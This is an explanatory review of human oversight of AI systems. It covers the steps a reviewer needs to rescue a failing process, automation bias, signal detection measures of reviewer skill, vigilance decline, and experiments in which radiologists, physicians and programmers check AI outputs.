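# When a Human Overseer Can Rescue an AI-Driven Process: Unaided Judgement, Structured Information and Procedural Backing

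## What rescuing an AI-driven process involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals rely on it for software that reads scans, employers rely on it for software that ranks job applicants, and European law requires it for high-risk uses of AI. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define it as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risks sufficiently (*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar).

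A patient has a head scan after a fall, and a program that searches the images for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) marks nothing. The radiologist looks at the same images, sees a small bleed close to the bone and reports it, and the patient gets treatment. The radiologist is an *overseer*, a person responsible for watching an AI system and intervening when it fails. More specifically, the radiologist is a *reviewer*, an overseer who checks individual outputs or actions before or after they take effect. The correction is a *rescue*, an intervention in which someone notices an AI failure and changes the outcome for the better in time. A correct report that reached the ward after the patient had deteriorated would be too late to count as a rescue.

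*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,409 such scans from 67 Moscow medical institutions. Of these scans, 1,101 showed a bleed. Three commercial programs missed 45 of the bleeds and marked bleeding on 293 scans that had none. The radiologists repeated none of these errors, so their *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer detects, was 338 out of 338. They also raised 16 *false alarms*, cases where a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct AI output, by leaving out 12 real bleeds and reporting 4 that did not exist.

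The perfect catch rate may be overstated. The two experts who set the correct answers could see both the programs' results and the radiologists' reports, so they were more likely to miss a bleed that both had missed. The radiologists were also free to ignore the programs, and nobody knows how many of the 338 corrections came from checking the AI and how many from reading the scan independently.

### The steps of a rescue

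A reviewer can rescue the process only if the failure leaves a visible trace. The reviewer then has to notice it, judge that the AI is wrong, know what to do instead, have the power to do it, and act in time.

Anyone who can read a head scan can see the trace that a bleed leaves, whether or not the program marks it. Errors in other work can be harder to detect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Sometimes the agent delivered correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, and many were highly confident when they did. Some never found a trace of the defect because they ran only generic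 checks, which could not have exposed it. Others had evidence of the defect in front of them but misjudged it.

An overseer who knows that the AI is wrong must still decide what to do about it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was right in one version and wrong in the other. When the estimate was wrong, the share of responses with the right diagnostic category fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, a drop that chance could explain. The share with the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, fell further, from 84.0% to 67.3%. The researchers infer that trainees who describe a lesion correctly may still follow the AI's bad advice on what to do next.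 The evidence is weak, since the study had only 20 trainees and used no real images, but it is a reason to treat judging and knowing what to do as separate steps.

A reviewer can lack power for an obvious reason, such as a broken stop button, or a less obvious one, such as an organisation that disregards whatever the reviewer says. Reviewers also lack time more often than one might expect. Khoruzhaya and colleagues note that when bleeds of this kind expand, most do so in the first 6 to 24 hours, and cite an average of 5.9 hours in emergency departments between the order for a scan and the final report.

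Since every step has to succeed, the probability of a rescue is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones went well:

P(rescue) = P(trace) × P(notice) × P(judge) × P(know) × P(power) × P(time)

In an invented example where each of the six steps goes right 95% of the time, the product is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so roughly a quarter of failures get through even though no step is obviously weak. If the chance of noticing the problem drops to 0.30 and the other five steps stay at 0.95, the product falls to 0.23. Perfecting those five steps raises it only to 0.30, whereas doubling the chance of noticing raises it to 0.46. A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so a better stop button helps very little if the reviewer is unlikely to notice the problem.

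The formula simplifies real rescues, because tiredness impairs several steps at once and a reviewer can skip some of them. A radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the program's result, and reports the bleed, doesn't have to judge the program. In the breast-imaging study, the more advanced trainees who saw a wrong estimate for a malignant case chose the right next step 96% of the time but the right category only 76% of the time, so some of them chose the right next step despite choosing the wrong category.

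### What the reviewer needs

The steps describe an event. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
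- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

The conditions line up with the steps, though not one to one.

| Step | In the head-scan case | Condition it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves a visible trace | The blood shows on images the radiologist can open | Epistemic access |
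| The reviewer notices it | The radiologist looks at the right region with enough attention | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions |
| The reviewer judges the AI wrong | The radiologist takes the bright patch for blood and not for bone | Epistemic access |
| The reviewer knows what to do | The radiologist knows what to report and whom to call | Epistemic access |
| The reviewer has the power to do it | The radiologist's report overrides the program's result | Causal power |
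| The reviewer acts in time | The report reaches the treating doctor while treatment can still help | Causal power, self-control, fitting intentions |

Most of the steps in the table depend on epistemic access. This fits the programming study, where people could reject the code but didn't know that they should. Self-control requires more than being sober and rested. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues count that as a loss of self-control, and the fault lies in the job. Fitting intentions belong to no single step, because they affect both whether a reviewer looks for problems and whether the reviewer acts on them. For example, a hiring manager who must also check the hiring software for unfairness has conflicting intentions if the only remedy is to interview candidates who look weaker on paper.

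According to the same paper, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. A reviewer without the power to change anything is therefore not responsible for the result, even if their job description assigns them that responsibility.

The weak spot of this account is the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge and power. They also hold that overseers know enough when they know enough to achieve their objectives, which makes the condition hard to check in advance. After any missed bleed, one can conclude that the radiologist's epistemic access was insufficient. The steps are easier to measure, because an experimenter can count how many people noticed a defect and how many of those then fixed it, but the conditions are more useful for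 deciding what to change.

### Three aims and two tests

What counts as success depends on what the overseer is there to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, the person takes over when the AI fails outright or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the program cannot process a scan and the radiologist reads it alone. In *error detection*, the person has to spot that the AI's answer is inadequate and decide whether to override it. In *synergy*, the person corrects the AI's errors and leaves its good answers alone, reliably enough that the two together outperform either alone. The Moscow radiologists did very well at error detection, but full synergy would also have required them to accept the 12 bleeds that the programs had found and they had missed.

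Two tests show whether a reviewer is worth having. First, the reviewer and AI together should beat the AI alone. Otherwise, the review spoils at least as many outputs as it fixes. Second, they should do at least as well as the same person working without the AI. If they do worse, the AI has impaired that person's judgement.

In Moscow, the radiologists easily passed the first test: they made 338 corrections and raised 16 false alarms, which lifted accuracy from about 90% to 99.5%. The second test can't be applied there because every radiologist had access to the programs' results. Researchers who want to apply it have to design their study to include the comparison, for example by recording people's answers before they see the AI's, as in the heart-sound experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

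A reviewer can pass one test and fail the other, for example by doing better than an unaided person but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people tried to pick out fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. On a bird-identification task in the same experiment, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%, which passes both tests. The researchers suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when to trust it.

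The opposite split, in which the reviewer beats the AI but does worse than the unaided human, appears in cases where the AI is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked at brain-vessel scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the markings and 23.3% with them. They still improved on the AI, which was wrong on all of these scans, but they would have done far better without it. Very experienced readers gave the same share of unremarkable ratings either way. Cases chosen because the AI failed on them can't measure overall accuracy, but they are the cases in which a reviewer has to rescue the process.

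People with AI tend to outperform people without it, but do worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.53, where *g* is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever of the two was better. Matching the better of the two is harder than passing the first test, since the better one is sometimes the human. The experiments vary so much that neither average predicts the result in any particular workplace, and many of them study joint work in general rather than review.

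A closer example of oversight is g-AMIE, a diagnostic AI that interviews patients and drafts notes for a physician to check afterwards. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), the physicians' review did not reliably improve the diagnoses, and independent evaluators found that the physicians had not made appropriate edits to 43.3% of the messages to patients. The researchers note that the physicians had no dedicated training in this kind of oversight.

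The right test depends on the realistic alternative. Where law or ethics rules out using the AI alone, the second test matters more. Where a company adds a reviewer to a system that would otherwise run by itself, the first test matters more. Average accuracy also counts a missed bleed and an unnecessary second look as equal mistakes, although hospitals would not. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

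### Automation bias and the supports for a reviewer

The pull that the inexperienced aneurysm readers felt is called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows a wrong instruction or marking, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. When the suggested category was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system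 nearly always works, so the bias is not plain laziness, and a more reliable AI can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

*Unaided judgement* is a reviewer's assessment based only on the AI's output and the reviewer's own skill, without explanations, confidence signals, checklists or other support. The reviewer differs from the unaided human in the second test, who does the task without any AI.

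*Structured information* is evidence organised to help a reviewer find errors, such as sources, stated assumptions, known error rates or a *confidence signal*, which is a displayed estimate of how likely an output is to be right. It helps with the early steps by making the trace easier to see and interpret. *Procedural backing* means the rules, time, authority and protection that let a reviewer question or stop the system. Much of it helps with the later steps, though time to look also helps with noticing. An organisation can also add further layers of checking above the individual reviewer. Sterz and colleagues warn that rules can also discourage overrides, because reviewers who must file a report after each one, and who doubt that their explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a bad output stand.

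## What theory says about unaided judgement

A reviewer without supports has only their own skill, so the value of unaided judgement depends on whether people can learn to catch AI errors. Psychologists began arguing in the 1950s about when to trust a professional's intuition, which is a closely related question.

### When intuition becomes a skill

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, came to that question from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the mistakes people make when they trust their first impressions. Gary Klein had studied people whose first impressions were remarkably good, such as fire crew commanders. The two researchers expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

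Fire commanders have no time to list their options and compare them. Most thought of only one option, not the two that Klein and his colleagues had expected. The scene resembled fires they had dealt with before, which brought a plausible action to mind. The commander then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, the crew did it. If it had a flaw, the commander adjusted it, and turned to another option only when no adjustment would do. Klein calls this a *recognition-primed decision*. It combines quick recognition with a slower mental check, and it relies on a stock of patterns that takes a decade or more to build.

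Experts often can't describe the patterns they use. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular infants and identified a set of signs, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults.

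Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition becomes a skill only under two conditions. The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants give early signs, and the people who deal with them soon find out whether they were right. Public information offers no such signs of a share's future price, because the current price would already reflect them.

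Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens *wicked*. His example is an early 20th-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The physician tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he infected the patients himself because he didn't wash his hands in between.

People who lack the skill still have intuitions, and these feel just like skilled ones. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak information can be very consistent. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment it came from and the person's chance to learn that environment, and giving little weight to how sure the person feels.

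### Applying the conditions to AI errors

Checking an AI often fails both conditions. Clumsy wording used to be a fair sign that a machine had gone wrong, but a language model's errors are as fluent as the rest of its output. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, says that persuasive outputs are becoming harder to judge. Cues can also stop being useful. A reviewer who has learned that a program tends to invent dates may keep checking dates after an update that fixed this but left the program prone to misreading tables. Gaube and colleagues add that some warning signs drift over time or emerge only in aggregate. For example, if a hiring program scores women slightly too low, each individual score may still look right.

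Feedback is usually worse. Suppose a claims handler approves an AI's incorrect refusal of an insurance claim. If the claimant doesn't appeal, the handler hears nothing, just as after a correct refusal. This makes the environment wicked as well as uninformative, because each undetected error looks like further evidence that the AI is reliable. Organisations can supply some of the missing feedback by planting known errors in a reviewer's work (error seeding).

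A good doctor or programmer can still miss an AI's mistakes. Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they think is the normal case. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, reading a head scan and telling when a program has misread one are different skills. The Moscow radiologists could use the first skill because they had the images. The programmers who missed silent defects had to judge code that somebody else had written, without the usual signs of trouble. Unaided review therefore looks most promising where the reviewer can redo the task from the raw material, in a field where people acquire real skill.

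Klein would add that experts are good at noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern. That ability should help them notice AI failures that look strange, but it is little help with failures that look ordinary.

In recognition-primed decisions, it may also matter who thinks of the answer first. Working alone, an expert recognises the situation and then checks the option that comes to mind. When an AI has already proposed something, the expert may go straight to the check, and can accept a wrong proposal that sounds workable without ever thinking of the right one. Kahneman and Klein don't discuss this case, but they describe a similar effect called anchoring. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 then estimate the average about $35,000 higher than people who are first asked about $30,000. People confidently deny that the first figure influenced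 them.

### The broken leg

Much of Kahneman's scepticism goes back to Paul Meehl, a psychologist who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert forecasts with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the experts had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a later review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which the formula was more accurate in 63, the human in 8, and neither in 65. They attribute much of the difference to consistency, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same case and people often don't.

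Meehl allowed for an exception, which psychologists call the *broken leg*. If a formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. That person may weigh age, habits and taste in films no better than the formula does, but they have a decisive fact that the formula lacks.

A radiologist can be in the same position. Contrast dye from an earlier procedure can show up on a head scan as a bright patch that looks like blood. A radiologist who knows about the procedure has good reason to overrule a program that has only the images.

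A human overseer can correct a formula when they know a decisive fact it omits, such as that the person predicted to go to the cinema has just broken a leg, but such facts are rare. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their bad corrections outnumber their good ones. Feelings that a patient is somehow different are usually more common than broken legs, harder to confirm and far less decisive.

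How much freedom to give a reviewer thus depends heavily on what the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't. A caseworker who has met the family may know a great deal that isn't in the database. A moderator who sees the same post as the program can add only general knowledge, and a modern AI has plenty of that too. Kahneman and Klein still agree that algorithms need continuous human supervision, partly because the conditions an algorithm was built for may change.

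### Sensitivity and criterion

Kahneman and Klein explain when a reviewer can acquire skill, but not how to measure it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes measuring that skill with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen.

Suppose every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, from none to overwhelming. Wrong outputs make a stronger impression on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. The results depend on two separate quantities. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and correct outputs, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a higher *c* means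 the reviewer is more reluctant to reject. Langer and colleagues call this tendency response bias.

If *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects), then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. These formulas assume that the impressions from both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

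In an invented example, a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 of the 100 errors (a catch rate of 60%) and rejects 990 of the 9,900 good outputs (a false-alarm rate of 10%). Sensitivity is the z-score of the catch rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53.

The manager, tired of seeing good work rejected, asks for fewer false alarms, and the reviewer cuts the false-alarm rate to 2%. If sensitivity stays the same, z(H) = 1.53 − 2.05 = −0.52, giving a catch rate of about 30%.

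| | Before the complaint | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 60% | about 30% |
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Good outputs rejected, out of 9,900 | 990 | 198 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 5.7% | 13% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.51 | 1.29 |

The reviewer now looks more careful because a larger share of the rejections are justified, but the old habits would have caught twice as many errors. To keep the 60% catch rate with only 2% false alarms, the reviewer would need a sensitivity of about 2.31. Pressure from a manager can move the criterion, but raising sensitivity requires something else, such as better evidence or training.

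Where the threshold should sit depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold:

β\* = [P(correct) / P(error)] × [(V<sub>CR</sub> + C<sub>FA</sub>) / (V<sub>H</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>)]

The threshold β\* is a likelihood ratio. Rejecting an output has the higher expected value when the reviewer's impression is more than β\* times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a correct one. V<sub>CR</sub> is the value of accepting a correct output, V<sub>H</sub> is the value of catching an error, C<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, and C<sub>M</sub> is the cost of a miss.

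With 1% errors and equal stakes, β\* is 99, so the reviewer in the example should reject almost nothing and would catch about one error in a hundred. Active review makes sense only when misses are much more harmful than false alarms. If correct decisions have no value beyond the harm they avoid, the 10% setting is best when a miss does about 45 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the 2% setting when it does about 14 times as much. Hospitals looking for bleeds may well face ratios like these, though a company checking marketing copy probably doesn't.

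The formula also defines common complaints about reviewers more exactly. Reviewers who over-rely on AI set a threshold that lets too much through for the stakes involved, while reflexively suspicious reviewers set one that lets too little through. A test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so a fair test also needs to include some true but surprising statements.

Perfect scores have to be corrected before sensitivity can be calculated, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count of hits or false alarms and one to the total. For the Moscow radiologists, this gives a sensitivity of about 5.5. That is so high that either the programs' errors were obvious to anyone trained to read scans or the perfect catch rate was overstated.

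### Sensitivity can fall as the AI improves

Sensitivity depends on both the reviewer and the particular set of errors. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. For each of four commercial programs of similar accuracy, they collected pairs of photographs of different people that the program would have declared a match at a given security setting. They asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person.

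The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest settings and 21% at the strictest, where a program makes far fewer errors. Sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. The strictest settings had removed the false matches that people find easy to spot and left the pairs that look alike to both humans and machines.

Sensitivity also depended on the program. At the strictest settings, it was 1.44 for one program's errors and 1.06 for another's, although the two were about equally accurate on the usual benchmarks. An organisation that relies on human review might therefore do better with the program whose errors people detect more easily, even if its error rate is slightly higher.

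The volunteers also rejected about a third of the genuine matches. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers picked the genuine pairs that the programs rated least similar, and three-quarters of all the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". Real reviewers usually work with worse images than the uniformly high-quality photographs used here, and they usually see the program's verdict, which the volunteers did not.

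An AI's verdict can shift a person's criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy or sensitivity, but people who got them needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. Prior knowledge of such puzzles was associated with higher sensitivity but did not protect against the shift.

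That study shows that two groups with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes, which matters when one kind is much more harmful than the other. It doesn't show that recommendations make people less likely to catch AI errors, because the participants were looking for themes.

Signal detection theory also requires an agreed definition of error. Langer and colleagues want to apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, which they note requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Without that standard, a reviewer's catch rate is undefined. If a hiring program recommends men and women at different rates, for example, one reviewer may reject its list as unfair while another accepts it because equally qualified candidates got equal scores.

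### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

Reviewers often have their own answer that conflicts with the AI's, rather than only an impression that the AI is wrong. The In-Mind article uses a hypothetical diagnostic program that is right 90% of the time, overseen by doctors who are right 80% of the time, to examine how often the doctors could tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones.

For a yes-or-no question, and if the two make their errors independently, there are four possibilities.

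| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | 72% | 18% |
| **Program wrong** | 8% | 2% |

The doctor and the program disagree in 26% of cases, and the program is right in 69% of those (18 of every 26). A doctor who knows only that the program disagrees should therefore defer to it. Always deferring would give 90% accuracy but make the doctor redundant, while never deferring would make the program redundant and lower accuracy to 80%.

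The doctor improves on the program alone only by saving more cases from the 8% than they spoil from the 18%, so they must be more than 2.25 times as likely to hold firm when the program is wrong as when it is right. If the doctor could always tell which of them was right, the pair would reach 98% accuracy, so the potential gain is large. A decisive fact such as a broken leg easily meets the 2.25 threshold, because such a fact is far more likely to contradict the program when the program is wrong. Confidence in one's first answer may not meet it, for the reasons Kahneman and Klein give.

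People fall short of this bar in experiments. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. People kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but they also kept their own wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI disagreed, they were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one. In the In-Mind example, doctors with those habits would score about 84.5%, better than doctors alone but worse than the program alone.

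The calculation assumes independent errors, but real errors often coincide. *Error overlap* is the extent to which a reviewer and an AI go wrong on the same cases. If the doctor also misjudges half of the cases that the program gets wrong, the doctor could rescue at most 5% of all cases instead of 8%. If the doctor misjudges all of them, no cases can be rescued, however well the doctor handles disagreement. When a question has more than two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong.

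Berger and colleagues found signs of such overlap when they tested another arrangement. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Overall accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people received the AI's advice directly, but almost 12 points lower on the cases where the AI was wrong. The tiebreaker sided against a wrong AI only 47% of the time, so the second person tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The arrangement improved average accuracy because the AI was right 77% of the time, but it would poorly suit an organisation whose main worry is the AI's failures.

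### Long watches and rare errors

Both calculations treat the reviewer as equally alert all day. During the Second World War, radar operators looking for submarines missed more as their watch went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to measure the decline. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps and respond whenever it made a double jump, which it did 12 times every half-hour for two hours. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, after which performance declined only slightly. Psychologists call this drop the *vigilance decrement*.

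Later researchers disagreed about what exactly declines. A tired watcher may see less well (a loss of sensitivity), or may come to expect fewer signals and respond less readily (a change of criterion). Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found a loss of sensitivity when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016), in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*, argued that much of the apparent loss could be a statistical artefact, because false alarms in these tasks are often too rare to measure a shift in criterion properly.

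The dispute affects the choice of remedy, because reminders and incentives might correct a shifted criterion but would do less for failing sensitivity. It also bears on which overseers are at risk. Someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles has a job much like the task Mackworth studied, unlike a lawyer who checks AI drafts at their own pace and can reread a doubtful passage. A content moderator comparing a fast stream of posts with a memorised policy works in conditions close to those in which Parasuraman found a real loss of sensitivity.

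People are more likely to miss rare targets, even in a short session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They missed more because they had got used to answering "no" and gave up the search sooner, although the tools were no harder to see.

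Some misses of rare targets may have been slips of the finger. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with harder displays that imitated luggage X-rays, where letting people correct their answers did not solve the problem. They concluded that rarity mainly shifts the criterion for reporting a target, so people miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

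The effect also holds outside the laboratory. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

All of these people knew what they were looking for, but a reviewer of AI output often doesn't, so we can't assume the percentages for tools and tumours hold for false statements in a report. The shift in criterion seems likely to carry over, because it depends on how often people expect to find something. The shift is partly sensible, since under the formula for the best threshold reviewers should also reject less as errors become rarer. The danger is that they adjust to the rarity of errors and forget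 how much harm a miss can do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

As an AI improves, its remaining errors therefore become rarer and harder to see, and both changes make the reviewer's job harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the general problem in factories and power plants. Because designers consider human operators unreliable, they automate what they can and leave the operators the rest, which is usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

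People become worse at monitoring the longer they do it, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge concluded that when almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm could monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed.

She also saw a deeper difficulty. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, only whether the result looks acceptable. Sterz and colleagues point out the same irony in AI, that the people whose flaws the system was supposed to overcome end up overseeing it.

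Automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over. An operator who rarely controls the plant by hand becomes less skilled at it and loses track of the plant's current state, so in an emergency they must first work out what is happening. Emergencies are also unusual and demand more skill than routine running. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day still had operators who had learned the work by hand, but that the next generation would not have that experience. Researchers have since measured a loss of skill among endoscopists who worked with AI.

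Bainbridge's point about practice applies more to some reviewers than to others. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the program's result keeps practising, while one who only approves the program's reports does not. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or regular time on a simulator where that was impractical. Both remedies cost money, and more reliable systems require more spending on training because their operators get less practice from failures.

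## Experiments on experts working with an AI that fails

Theory predicts that experts will miss AI errors that look ordinary, especially when nobody tells them afterwards whether they or the AI was right. Researchers can test this by planting wrong advice in a task with known answers and counting how often experts accept it. Most of these experiments involve doctors, and the researchers usually write or edit the AI's answers so that every participant sees the same errors.

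### A program that gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) had 48 people listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each one as normal or abnormal, with an AI offering its own classification. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced. The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation.

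The recordings came in four blocks of ten, half of them abnormal, and the AI got worse with each block. In the last block it was wrong every time. The on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

| Block | AI accuracy | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal | Expected disagreements with an 80% accurate listener |
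|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

The last column describes a hypothetical listener who is right 80% of the time alone and whose errors are independent of the AI's. This listener would disagree with the AI about three times as often in the last block as in the first. So although participants didn't learn the right answers as they went along, the AI's breakdown still showed up as more frequent disagreement.

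Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which is still roughly neutral, although the system had just been wrong ten times in a row.

Their accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the catch rate for that block, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

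Half the participants followed a judge-first procedure, in which they recorded an answer, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. The accuracy of their first answers did not change significantly across the blocks, even in the last one, where they saw the same mismatched pictures. The recordings hadn't become harder, so people must have been giving up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone (81% against 90%). In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided baseline.

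The researchers had predicted that judging first would protect people, but in the last block the judge-first group scored 52% and the other group 65%. The groups' patterns across the four blocks differed significantly, but the reported spread of scores gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the last block, from 27 points worse to 2 points better for the judge-first group. The last-block result is weak evidence that judging first did harm, but fairly good evidence that it didn't rescue many cases in that block.

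Falling confidence may explain why people abandoned right answers. The judge-first group became less sure of their first answers over successive blocks, although those answers were no less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgement when they should have questioned the program.

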